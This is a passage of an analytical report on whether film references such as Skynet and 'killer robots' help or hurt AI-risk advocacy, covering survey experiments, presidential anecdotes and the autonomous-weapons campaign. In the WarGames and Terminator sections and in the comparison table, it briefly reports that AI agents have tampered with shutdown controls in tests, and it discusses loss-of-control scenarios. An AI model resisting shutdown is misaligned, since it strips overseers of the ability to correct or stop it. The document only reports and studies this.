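In Ord's account, scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters. In 1980 the Alvarezes, a father and son, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then went to Congress and won bipartisan support for a programme to search for dangerous objects. After that, in July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left a mark in the clouds that Ord said was about the size of the Earth. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed in 1998. Ord said they "made quite a splash in the public consciousness"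 while the astronomers were getting their support, and that the support stayed bipartisan.

The passage that skluug quoted begins with the comet and omits the sentences just before it, in which astronomers have already won over both parties. The omission matters because, by Ord's account, the films came too late to start the programme. They could have helped protect it or increase its funding, and Ord thought they had, but he gave no budget figures or votes to show how much. He had also studied these events rather than taken part in them. He described the astronomers as "a bit lucky" with the films and the comet, and when his interviewers asked whether other risks could follow the same path, he was not optimistic.

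By the time of the interview, astronomers believed they had found all four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across with orbits near the Earth's, and about 95 percent of the roughly 920 between 1 and 10 kilometres. Their work consisted mostly of searching with telescopes, whereas the heroes of *Armageddon* fly to an asteroid and blow it up. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the methods engineers had proposed for deflecting asteroids would work on one big enough to threaten humanity's survival. The films apparently did no harm by showing the wrong solution, because the astronomers already had a plan and needed only support for it.

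Ord's estimates also suggest that films are a poor guide to which dangers deserve attention. He put the chance that an asteroid or comet would end humanity's future within a century at about one in a million, the chance for supervolcanoes at about one in 10,000, and the chance for AI at one in ten. Yet asteroids are much better known than supervolcanoes. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether this was because supervolcanoes make worse films, since they erupt without much warning and nobody can fly off to stop them. Ord, who studies catastrophes for a living, admitted that he still had a little trouble taking supervolcanoes seriously, partly because the name sounded like something from a comic book, although this gave him no reason to doubt the science.

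### Biden and Mission: Impossible

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, came out in July 2023, and Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The connection between the two comes from a remark by Bruce Reed, the aide who watched the film with Biden. Critics later used the remark as evidence that fiction was driving policy. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, reported it for the Associated Press and dated the screening only to "one weekend".

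Reed's remark began "if he hadn't already been concerned", but the rest of the article shows that Biden was already concerned. In June, before the film's release, he told civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed to explain the subject. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his Cabinet. The order also built on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from the leading companies. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing for rules on the harms AI was already causing.

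Boak and O'Brien trace the part of the order on labelling AI-generated material to fakes that Biden had seen and heard. Staff had shown him fake images of himself and his dog, and he had heard software that can fake a whole conversation from only three seconds of someone's voice. He made labelling a priority, and the order told the Commerce Department to write guidance on it. Nobody has reported a similar link between the film and any part of the order. The requirement that leading developers share their safety test results with the government is closest to the film's subject, but the companies' earlier commitments are a simpler explanation for it.

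Retellings soon left out Reed's "if". Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's villain had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, dated his concern from the film, which is the opposite of what Reed said. At most, the film added some urgency to an order that Biden's staff had many other reasons to write. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

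### What Skynet may lack

In each case, officials could find out whether the danger was real, knew roughly whose job it was to deal with it, and could act on it. Skynet compares badly on all three points, though less so than it did a few years ago.

| Film | What officials could check | Who was responsible | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Whether outsiders could reach military computers by telephone | The Pentagon and the NSA | Close open lines and set security standards |
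| *Deep Impact*, *Armageddon* | Whether a known asteroid is on course to hit the Earth | NASA | Search the sky and track what they find |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Cloned voices and fake images, though not the film's rogue AI | Mainly the Commerce Department and its standards institute | Label AI material and require test results |
| *The Terminator* | Whether AI systems resist shutdown in tests, though not whether one could take over | No agency with clear authority | Test systems before release and plan for shutdown, with no guarantee that either will work |

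*WarGames* illustrates the difference especially well because it contains two dangers. The first is that a teenager breaks into a military computer. The second is that the military has replaced the officers who launch its missiles with that computer, which continues the game after the boy wants to stop. The generals can't unplug it because the missile silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD. This second danger is very close to the problem with Skynet. Reagan's question about whether something like this could really happen covered both dangers, but Vessey's answer and the published text of NSDD-145 deal with outsiders who break into systems or intercept messages. Human officers still controlled the real missiles, so nobody in the Pentagon had the second problem to fix.

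*The Terminator* opened in October 1984, a month after Reagan signed the directive. If he had watched it and asked Vessey the same question, the correct answer would have been no. Lieutenant General Shanahan could still give senators much the same answer in 2019. The answer today would be more complicated, because researchers have since seen AI agents tamper with shutdown controls in tests. But these tests show only that the first step is possible. Ord said that once astronomers have spotted an asteroid, they need only high school physics to work out when it will arrive, and no similar calculation exists for loss of control.

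The NSA wanted the job of securing computers, and it kept rewriting the directive, NSDD-145, until it got it. For asteroids, the obvious agency is NASA, which now has a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, as Science Friday's *If An Asteroid Were Headed For Earth, Would We Be Ready?* mentions. But no agency had clear authority to stop a dangerous AI release, as Jeff Alstott told senators in 2023. A senator worried by *The Terminator* would have had nobody to call who could both check the danger and act on the answer. Giving one agency that power could also cause trouble, as it did when the NSA's broad new role turned Congress against NSDD-145.

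A partial remedy can be worthwhile. Searching for asteroids was useful even though nobody could deflect the biggest ones, and Wiblin suggested that the search went quickly because it was cheap enough for one country to do alone. A single government could likewise begin some work on AI, such as collecting incident reports or testing whether models resist shutdown, without knowing how to control a superintelligence. Restraining AI development in several countries at once would be much harder.

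Reagan and Biden each watched a film in his own time and had a staff who could look into it, advantages that few advocates have. When Reagan described a film about a teenage hacker to legislators, they held back their smiles, probably because he was the president, and a general looked into his question. A scientist who brings up Skynet at a hearing can't count on the same politeness or follow-up. Even presidents may seldom act on what they watch. Reagan often watched films in the evening at Camp David, and journalists have had no reason to write about the ones that led to nothing.

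## What do experiments and surveys show?

Stories about presidents and films offer no comparison, since nobody knows what Reagan would have done about computer security if he had not watched *WarGames*. An experiment provides one by randomly choosing which participants see a film reference. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the reference.

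Researchers have tested how robot names, pictures of Skynet and whole films affect people's opinions, but they have apparently not tested legislators or their staff. A passing reference hardly changes the average person's opinion. Most of these experiments asked what people thought of a technology, though, and a witness at a hearing also needs to know how a reference will affect what listeners think of the witness.

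### Does the name change opinions?

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the phrase "killer robots" frightened people into opposing autonomous weapons, as critics of the campaign against the weapons had complained. She asked 1,000 Americans two questions through the polling firm YouGov. For the first, half read dry military language about weapons and half read about "lethal robots". For the second, half read about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

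The answers differed only slightly, within the margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons and supported the campaign whichever wording they read, and nearly 40 percent were strongly opposed. Carpenter concluded that the machines themselves frighten people, whatever they are called. She also checked for the opposite problem, that a comic-book name makes a serious subject look silly, and found no sign of it.

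However, if the name alarmed one person in ten and amused another one in ten, the two effects would cancel out and the average would barely change. To detect them, a survey would have to ask people directly whether the subject seemed serious.

Carpenter later ran a more elaborate version with her colleague Kevin Young, which they describe in Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about their research. They again questioned 1,000 Americans and varied the wording, and they also asked which hit films and television shows people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample got this list before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so the list primed only the first half.

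Neither the wording nor the order made a significant difference across the whole sample. When people explained their views in their own words, they wrote mostly about moral and tactical fears, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

These results are about autonomous weapons. People have a ready opinion on whether a machine should be allowed to kill, and a film may add little to it. They may find loss of control harder to judge, so a film could influence them more, in either direction.

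### What a sample of 1,000 can miss

"No significant difference" can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Suppose each group has 500 people and about half of each group opposes the weapons. Even if the wording has no effect at all, luck in who ends up in which group will make the two percentages differ a little. The typical size of that difference is the standard error:

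√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points. If 50 percent of one group opposed "autonomous weapons" and 54 percent of the other opposed "killer robots", the researchers could not distinguish that 4-point gap from chance.

Someone planning a study of this size needs a larger figure than 6 points. The smallest true effect it would detect at least four times in five is about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points. It would miss a true effect of exactly 6 points about half the time, because the measured effect would fall below 6 in about half of samples. It would detect a true effect of 5 points only about one time in three.

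The number of people needed to detect an effect rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. These figures are for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect when answers are near 50 percent.

| True difference between two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 15 points | about 175 |
| 9 points | about 485 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |

Carpenter's experiments are evidence against a large effect of the name, but they don't rule out a small one. A shift of 4 points might decide a referendum, but it would rarely matter to someone briefing three senators.

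Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen many of the science-fiction films on a list were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger if they saw the list before the questions about weapons. The finding is fragile because only the most devoted viewers reacted to this reminder of the films. If one person in ten counted as a devoted viewer, each half of the sample would contain about 50 of them, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points. Effects that stand out in groups this small often shrink when the study is repeated.

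If the finding holds up, it is some evidence against the idea that film references make people laugh off a warning, because the people who knew the films best took the danger more seriously when reminded of them.

### Pictures of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to testing *The Terminator* itself. In March 2020 they ran an experiment with 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both sentences or neither.

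The researchers separately assigned people to one of four picture groups. One group saw film villains (the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Ultron, the rogue AI from an *Avengers* film), another saw two friendly household robots, a third saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and the last saw no picture. People then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (against AI) to 4 (in favour).

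The pictures alone had no significant effect. Each group had around 500 people, and given how widely the scores varied, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 points. Skynet's average effect was therefore probably small.

The combination of picture and text mattered slightly. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence. This gap exaggerates Skynet's contribution, because these are the two extremes of 16 combinations and they differ in text as well as picture. People who read the Pandora's box sentence averaged 2.41 across all the pictures, so those who saw it with the villains were about 0.2 points lower. Even that figure is rough, because each combination had only about 120 people on average.

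Bingaman and colleagues found that people who saw an image of Skynet beside a sentence about the end of humanity supported AI less than people who read the same sentence without that image. This is some evidence that the image strengthens a warning, at least for members of the public. If it had made the warning look ridiculous, support for AI should have been higher among those who saw it. But the researchers did not ask whether the warning was believable, and the sentence had no named speaker whose reputation could suffer.

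The experiment also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The researchers suggested that people may have been too unfamiliar with AI to interpret the pictures without the text, but that is less likely now.

### Watching a whole film

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, gave people more fiction than a name or a still picture and found larger effects, though on a different subject. They ran three experiments with stories about young people who rebel against cruel governments. In each, some people read a passage from a novel and watched scenes from the film version. Everyone then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how justified various actions would be against a government that people saw as unjust.

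The first experiment used 272 adults from an online marketplace for small jobs. On average, people who had read and watched part of *Divergent* rated armed rebellion at 24, those given *The Hunger Games* rated it at 22, and a control group given no story rated it at 13. The second experiment, with 406 students, tested whether on-screen violence alone could produce this effect. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, while *The Hunger Games* again raised the ratings.

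In the third experiment, 99 students read and watched real news about anti-government protests in Thailand, including footage of tear gas and injuries. The news had little effect. Students who were given *The Hunger Games* instead rated violent protest at 30, compared with 23 for those given the news. Their rating was only 5 points above that of students who had seen nothing, a gap that could be due to chance. Jones and Paris also tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted, which makes significance easier to reach.

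The three experiments are good evidence that a story can change what people consider justified, at least for a few minutes. Jones and Paris found no evidence that dark fiction lowers trust in politicians, which counts against the common assumption that it does. In an article for Good Authority, they argue that the story's central lesson causes this change, because neither violence alone nor news of a real protest had the same effect.

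If they are right, the effect of *The Terminator* would depend on which lesson people take from it. One viewer may learn that nobody should hand control of weapons to a machine that might resist being switched off, while another may learn that brave people can always beat the machines. A senator who hears the word "Skynet" at a hearing is only reminded of a film seen years ago, which is much closer to Young and Carpenter's list of titles than to watching the film.

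In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues studied whether a film can make a technology easier to understand. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two complete films. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about journalists who interview a man who says he has built a time machine.

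Students who watched *Robot & Frank* said they had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. Their ratings were a point higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was nearly the same about two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use one: the difference was 0.16 points, and with so few students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7 points.

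Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect of the film on acceptance. The film made the idea clearer, students with a clearer idea felt that care robots fitted their values better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first step. The later steps are correlations, and a student who already liked robots might report a clear idea, matching values and willingness for that reason alone.

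The result on clarity fits the case for using Skynet as an explanation, because it suggests that a film can leave people with a clearer picture for weeks without changing what they want done. But the students were rating their own understanding. Someone who has watched *Terminator 2* may feel sure they know how an AI takeover would work, but wrongly imagine an army of metal skeletons. To find out whether a film improves understanding, a researcher would have to ask people to explain why a machine might resist being switched off, then score their answers.

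The robot in *Robot & Frank* is also friendly. The researchers expected that a film about a dangerous invention might make people less willing to accept robots, but they did not test such a film.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Surveys can also compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. This evidence is weaker than evidence from experiments because people choose what they watch. Someone who already loves machines may seek out films about them, and young men may both watch more science fiction and like new technology for reasons unrelated to films.

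In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that so far exist only in fiction: uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction supported both more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for age, income, politics and several other factors. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, and about 0.16 points more for transforming planets. Viewers were more supportive of mind uploading even though some of the best-known fiction about it is horrifying, such as a *Black Mirror* episode in which a man keeps uploaded minds as prisoners and servants.

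Young and Carpenter found that devoted science-fiction viewers were more hostile to autonomous weapons, so fans don't simply fear or love technology. Perhaps they react to what each machine is for. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used a national panel to study changes in support for AI, and found that science-fiction viewing was related to those changes only under certain conditions. Advocates therefore can't infer much about how a senator will vote from the senator's interest in science fiction.

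Familiarity with the films also limits what the experiments can measure. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Most people in a typical control group therefore probably know the story already, and the experiments with names and pictures measure the effect of one more reminder. They can't show what people would think about AI if *The Terminator* had never been made, because there is no American public that grew up without it to use as a comparison.

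### Warnings about AI in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tested actual warnings about AI, and the results suggest that a warning's content matters more than its style. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave American volunteers articles about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Some versions used human-like language about how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Of the 815 people whose answers counted, 718 read one of these versions. The wording made little or no difference to their views on almost every question.

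The other 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards they took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for both changes was very strong. The researchers calculated that the answers about society were more than 100,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about testing were about 37 times more likely.

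The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, such as whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI, and any mismatch between the two sets could have obscured a change. The study also had no comparison group. All 97 people read the warnings, so some of the shift may have come from answering a survey twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

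In a dispute about public support for autonomous weapons, both sides' accounts also suggest that facts about what a weapon does affect opinion in a way that its name does not. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Carpenter objected that he had offered only reasons in favour, and had not asked anyone to imagine the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians. Horowitz replied that her own survey had already shown opposition, and he wanted to test how firm it was. He expected that bad news about the weapons would increase it.

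In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested on 1,063 people which messages would move the public to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction came last in every demographic group. The researchers attribute the poor result for extinction messages partly to films, which they say lead audiences to associate an AI takeover with "superhero villains" rather than serious policy.

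Trippenbach and colleagues compared subjects, however, not messages with and without a film reference. They also give three explanations that don't involve films: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Any of these could account for the result. A message that fails to make voters protest can also still convince a legislator, whose job includes planning for things that voters would rather not think about.

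Politicians such as Booker and Foushee have a different concern, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi conclude otherwise in their 2025 article *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which SciTechDaily cites. But committees have limited time, so addressing both issues is harder for them than worrying about both is for voters.

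One set of tests did mention Hollywood in the message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. As they listened, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of the message. The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

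For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI hack. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Participants responded by naming films themselves, including *2001*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and *Terminator*. They also found the future dangers much more plausible than the July groups had.

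Engagious reasonably credits the hack for this, but the script had changed in several ways at once and nobody had randomly assigned participants to the two versions. The admission about Hollywood might have helped, done nothing, or slightly weakened a very strong story. The warning still worked with a roomful of people talking about *Terminator*. In July, participants had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so an advocate who wants a particular law may not need to win the argument about Skynet.

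### An experiment on officials

Officials could react differently from the people in all these studies, mainly because colleagues might laugh at them for taking a silly-sounding idea seriously. People answer online surveys alone, without that risk, so a survey can miss an effect on what people are willing to say in front of colleagues.

Science-fiction jokes might also have the opposite effect from the one advocates fear. Carpenter suggested in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that such jokes can help people in policy circles get along by easing tension in arguments and reminding people on opposite sides that they belong to the same slightly nerdy group. If so, laughter at a briefing might be a good sign for advocates.

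*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts each read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. The same method would work on officials, but these texts differ in author, subject and tone, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single feature. A test of *Terminator* references should use versions of one text that differ only in a sentence or two.

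Suppose legislative aides watch a four-minute video in which a scientist explains loss of control. One version doesn't mention any film. In another, the scientist says the danger resembles the part of *The Terminator* in which Skynet fights back against being switched off. In a third, the scientist says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*. The explanation that follows is identical in all three. Researchers assign versions by office rather than by person, since aides who share a room will discuss what they saw.

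The researchers would then measure several things separately:

- how competent and trustworthy the scientist seemed;
- whether the aide could explain, without prompting, why a machine with no survival instinct might resist shutdown;
- whether the aide would recommend a meeting, and whether the aide thought colleagues would laugh at the suggestion;
- whether the aide accepted a real offer of a further briefing.

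The question about colleagues would separate an aide's own opinion from the fear of looking foolish. If mentioning the film did not hurt the scientist's credibility but made aides expect laughter, advocates could safely mention it in private and avoid it in a public hearing. If it improved the explanations without harming anything else, they would have little reason to avoid it. A second survey two weeks later could ask aides to describe the danger from memory, which would show whether they remembered "Skynet" as "robots".

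Recruiting enough participants would be hard. To detect a 15-point difference between any two versions, the researchers would need about 175 offices for each, or 525 in all. Congress has 535 voting members, so almost every office would have to take part. State legislatures are a better place to start, because the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. Asking about AI policy both before and after the video would also help. If the two sets of answers are closely related, with a correlation of about 0.7, comparing them cuts the number of participants needed roughly in half. This would not help with ratings of the scientist's credibility, because participants can't give those before the video.

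*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, a more lifelike setting than a video. The survey measured how worried people were about AI, how confident they felt and how much priority they gave the problem, before and after the talk. A before-and-after survey of one talk can't show which part of it changed anyone's mind. Advocates who give the same briefing many times could test the effect of mentioning *The Terminator* by tossing a coin before each meeting to decide whether to bring it up.

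If ControlAI had used a coin toss to assign its 140 briefings in the British Parliament, it would have held about 70 of each kind. That would have been enough to detect a gap of a little over 20 percentage points in the share who agreed to support its statement. It would have missed a much smaller gap, but advocates who call the film a serious obstacle are predicting one of about 20 points.

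## What happened when campaigners chose the name "killer robots"?

Opponents of autonomous weapons have been asking governments to ban "killer robots" since 2012. They never ran a controlled test of how officials respond to the name. But campaigners and their critics argued about it in print from the start, which makes this the best-documented case of advocates adopting a science-fiction image instead of avoiding it.

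### The groups that first said no

Journalists were using *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about machines that rebel, to report on military robots as early as 2007. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who tested the campaign's wording on the public, recounts this history in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor, told reporters in 2008 that he saw no way for autonomous robots to tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. He co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers that asked established disarmament groups for help.

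The groups turned the scientists down. According to Carpenter, they worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. Their refusal is strong evidence of the giggle factor because they shared the scientists' concern for civilians. By Carpenter's count, the campaign started six years after scientists first raised the alarm. Fear of ridicule may not explain the whole delay, since small charities have few staff and the weapons did not yet exist, but she attributes the refusal itself to the hype.

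Attitudes shifted gradually. The scientists proposed limits at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke about the weapons in September 2011. In April 2012 Article 36, a weapons-law group, became the first campaign group to suggest an outright ban, according to Duck of Minerva, an international politics blog where Carpenter also writes. The earliest statement on the subject from any campaign group conceded that some people "may dismiss the development of autonomous military robots as 'science fiction'", then pointed to systems that armies had already deployed. More than a decade later, Hammond and Toner pre-emptively answered the same objection before Congress.

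### A legal report with a startling title

Seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. A month later Human Rights Watch, the best known of these groups, published a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report was subtitled "The Case against Killer Robots", but most of it was about law.

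Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classifies robotic weapons by how much a person controls each attack. With a human "in the loop", the robot fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it can choose targets and fire while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it does both without human intervention. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty against the last kind, and also against weapons whose operator supervises so little that the override has no practical effect. It acknowledged that such weapons did not yet exist and cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

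The legal case was that a robot could not follow rules that depend on human judgement. For example, soldiers must distinguish civilians from fighters, but a machine that can't understand intentions may not be able to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. Human Rights Watch also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience". The group added that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops were safe. It also argued that after an unlawful killing, it would be unfair to punish the commander or programmer and pointless to punish the robot.

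One of the campaign's main fears was that autonomous weapons would obey any order, which is nearly the opposite of Skynet's rebellion. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, later a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued that the most irreplaceable quality of human soldiers is their capacity to refuse orders. A dictator with autonomous weapons, he argued, would have an army that never refused, however immoral the order. Anderson and Waxman (2012) printed his argument in full in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*.

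### Why they chose the name

Mary Wareham, the campaign's first coordinator, told Nextgov in *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014) that the phrase "killer robots" was in the campaign's name "to be provocative and get attention", and called it "shameless campaigning". She also pointed out a diplomatic advantage: "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot."

Campaigners similarly told Carpenter that the label was always more about engaging the media than frightening anyone. In her 2014 article she adds a defensive motive. Reporters were going to use Terminator pictures whatever the campaign called itself, so campaigners adopted the insult themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, cited a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought people would have science fiction in mind even if nobody mentioned it, so it was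 better to bring it up and then move on to the real world.

The press linked the name to films at once. Smith's (2012) news-agency story on the report, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, began with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people without permission".

The public launch followed in London on 23 April 2013. *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013) called for a pre-emptive treaty ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations had met the day before, according to the coalition's *Campaign launch in London*. On launch day the campaign's mascot, a talking "friendly" robot named David Wreckham, performed for cameras in Parliament Square to show that the campaigners liked robots and objected only to arming them. They chose gears and crosshairs for their logo rather than a metal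 skull.

The name did not put off every engineer. In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a company whose clients included the Canadian and US militaries, publicly backed the campaign. Its chief technology officer, Ryan Gariepy, found the name a little sensationalist and not very specific, but was willing to use it if that was what society needed. But Clearpath and Human Rights Watch meant different things by it. Clearpath opposed robots that decide to use lethal force, while Human Rights Watch also included robots that choose to use non-lethal force against a person. Wareham said there had been a push away from a single definition, partly because the organisations wanted different results.

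### The charge of scaremongering

Critics objected within days. *Rage Against the Machines* (2012), from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, accused Human Rights Watch of "needless fear-mongering" about weapons that were highly unlikely ever to exist. It argued that every weapon belongs to a chain of command, and that no officer would want to replace subordinates with a machine less responsive to orders. It added that if a robot did start committing war crimes, its commander could override it or, failing that, blow it up by remote control.

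Some of this criticism was mistaken. Human Rights Watch proposed banning weapons with a human on the loop only when the supervision was too weak to matter, but the writer believed it wanted to ban them all. The argument about remote destruction is more interesting here because it assumes that people will always keep a working off switch. That assumption is reasonable for the weapons of 2012, but people who warn about loss of control dispute that it will always hold.

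The longest argument about tone took place on Lawfare, a website on national security law, and suggests that a Terminator joke need not ruin a serious discussion. Malinowski began his legal reply to two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, by hoping that neither was a cyborg sent from the future to mislead readers. A month later he wrote that film portrayals of robots are fanciful and sometimes silly and should not be the main frame of reference, but that dismissing science fiction entirely would be wrong. He then told his opponents that they would end up as villains or naive sidekicks in the film of their own times, and attached a clip of *Terminator 2* dubbed into Hindi. Wittes (2013), in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, urged readers to watch it to the end.

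Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor, was one of those opponents, but he described the exchange as thoughtful and serious, if sometimes playful. He was annoyed, however, by a petition email with the subject line "Stop Killer Robots". The email mentioned no film, but it described a child running into the street with a toy gun and a mother pleading for her child's life, and urged people to sign before it was too late. In *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots* (Wittes 2013), Malinowski admitted that the language was over-simplified. He said large organisations sometimes have to simplify and amplify their messages, and that he had never signed a petition that read like one of his Lawfare posts.

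Greg McNeal, a writer for Forbes, thought this was too lenient on Human Rights Watch. *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (Wittes, 2013) quotes his reply at length. McNeal showed that the organisation's own experts used the same phrases in a video and in articles, so the slogan was not confined to petitions and fund-raising appeals. Steve Goose, the organisation's arms director, had warned of a "march from science fiction to reality". McNeal regarded the strategy of telling policymakers that the public would be "horrified" as simply a fear campaign.

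Carpenter answered that a scare tactic has to scare people, and her survey had found that the name made no significant difference to public opinion. That is a good reply to the claim that the campaign manufactured public fear. But McNeal also thought the slogan was a poor way to discuss complicated legal and technical questions, and a poll on whether people oppose the weapons can't settle that.

The dispute over fear matters more to this campaign than it would to most because campaigners rely on the Martens Clause, which appeals to the public conscience. They cite opinion polls as evidence that the weapons offend that conscience. If their own slogan had created the offence, the argument would be circular.

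### Who mentioned the films in Geneva

In May 2014, governments held their first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists gave presentations, and delegates from 87 countries spoke. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" over a picture from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*.

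Carpenter, who was there, reports that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor. The speakers who mentioned science fiction favoured the weapons and used it to portray the campaign as hype. Nils Melzer, a legal expert, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons, which Carpenter took as a dig at the campaigners. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, accused them of relying on "pathos" and "hype".

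Campaigners talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers, and used "killer robots" only with the press and public. Wareham said they wrote in their first press release that they weren't talking about the Terminator, and kept repeating it. Campaigners told Carpenter that they were "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue in this way.

Carpenter's later, fuller study of the campaign, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), drew on in-depth interviews with leading advocates and her own observation at key campaign events. Scholars had often asserted that popular culture affects world politics, but few had studied how by watching people at work. This method is well suited to finding out why campaigners picked a name, because they can explain their reasons. It is weaker for judging whether the name worked, because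 advocates have an interest in thinking they chose well and the study had no similar campaign with a duller name for comparison.

Carpenter's claim that the campaign generally avoided science fiction also needs qualifying, because campaigners kept films out of the conference room but sometimes used science fiction in their publicity. Goose told reporters in October 2013 that the weapons could go from "a science fiction nightmare to a deadly reality", according to Human Rights Watch (2013). Carpenter's sources include two 2014 pieces by Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

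### Machines that protect people

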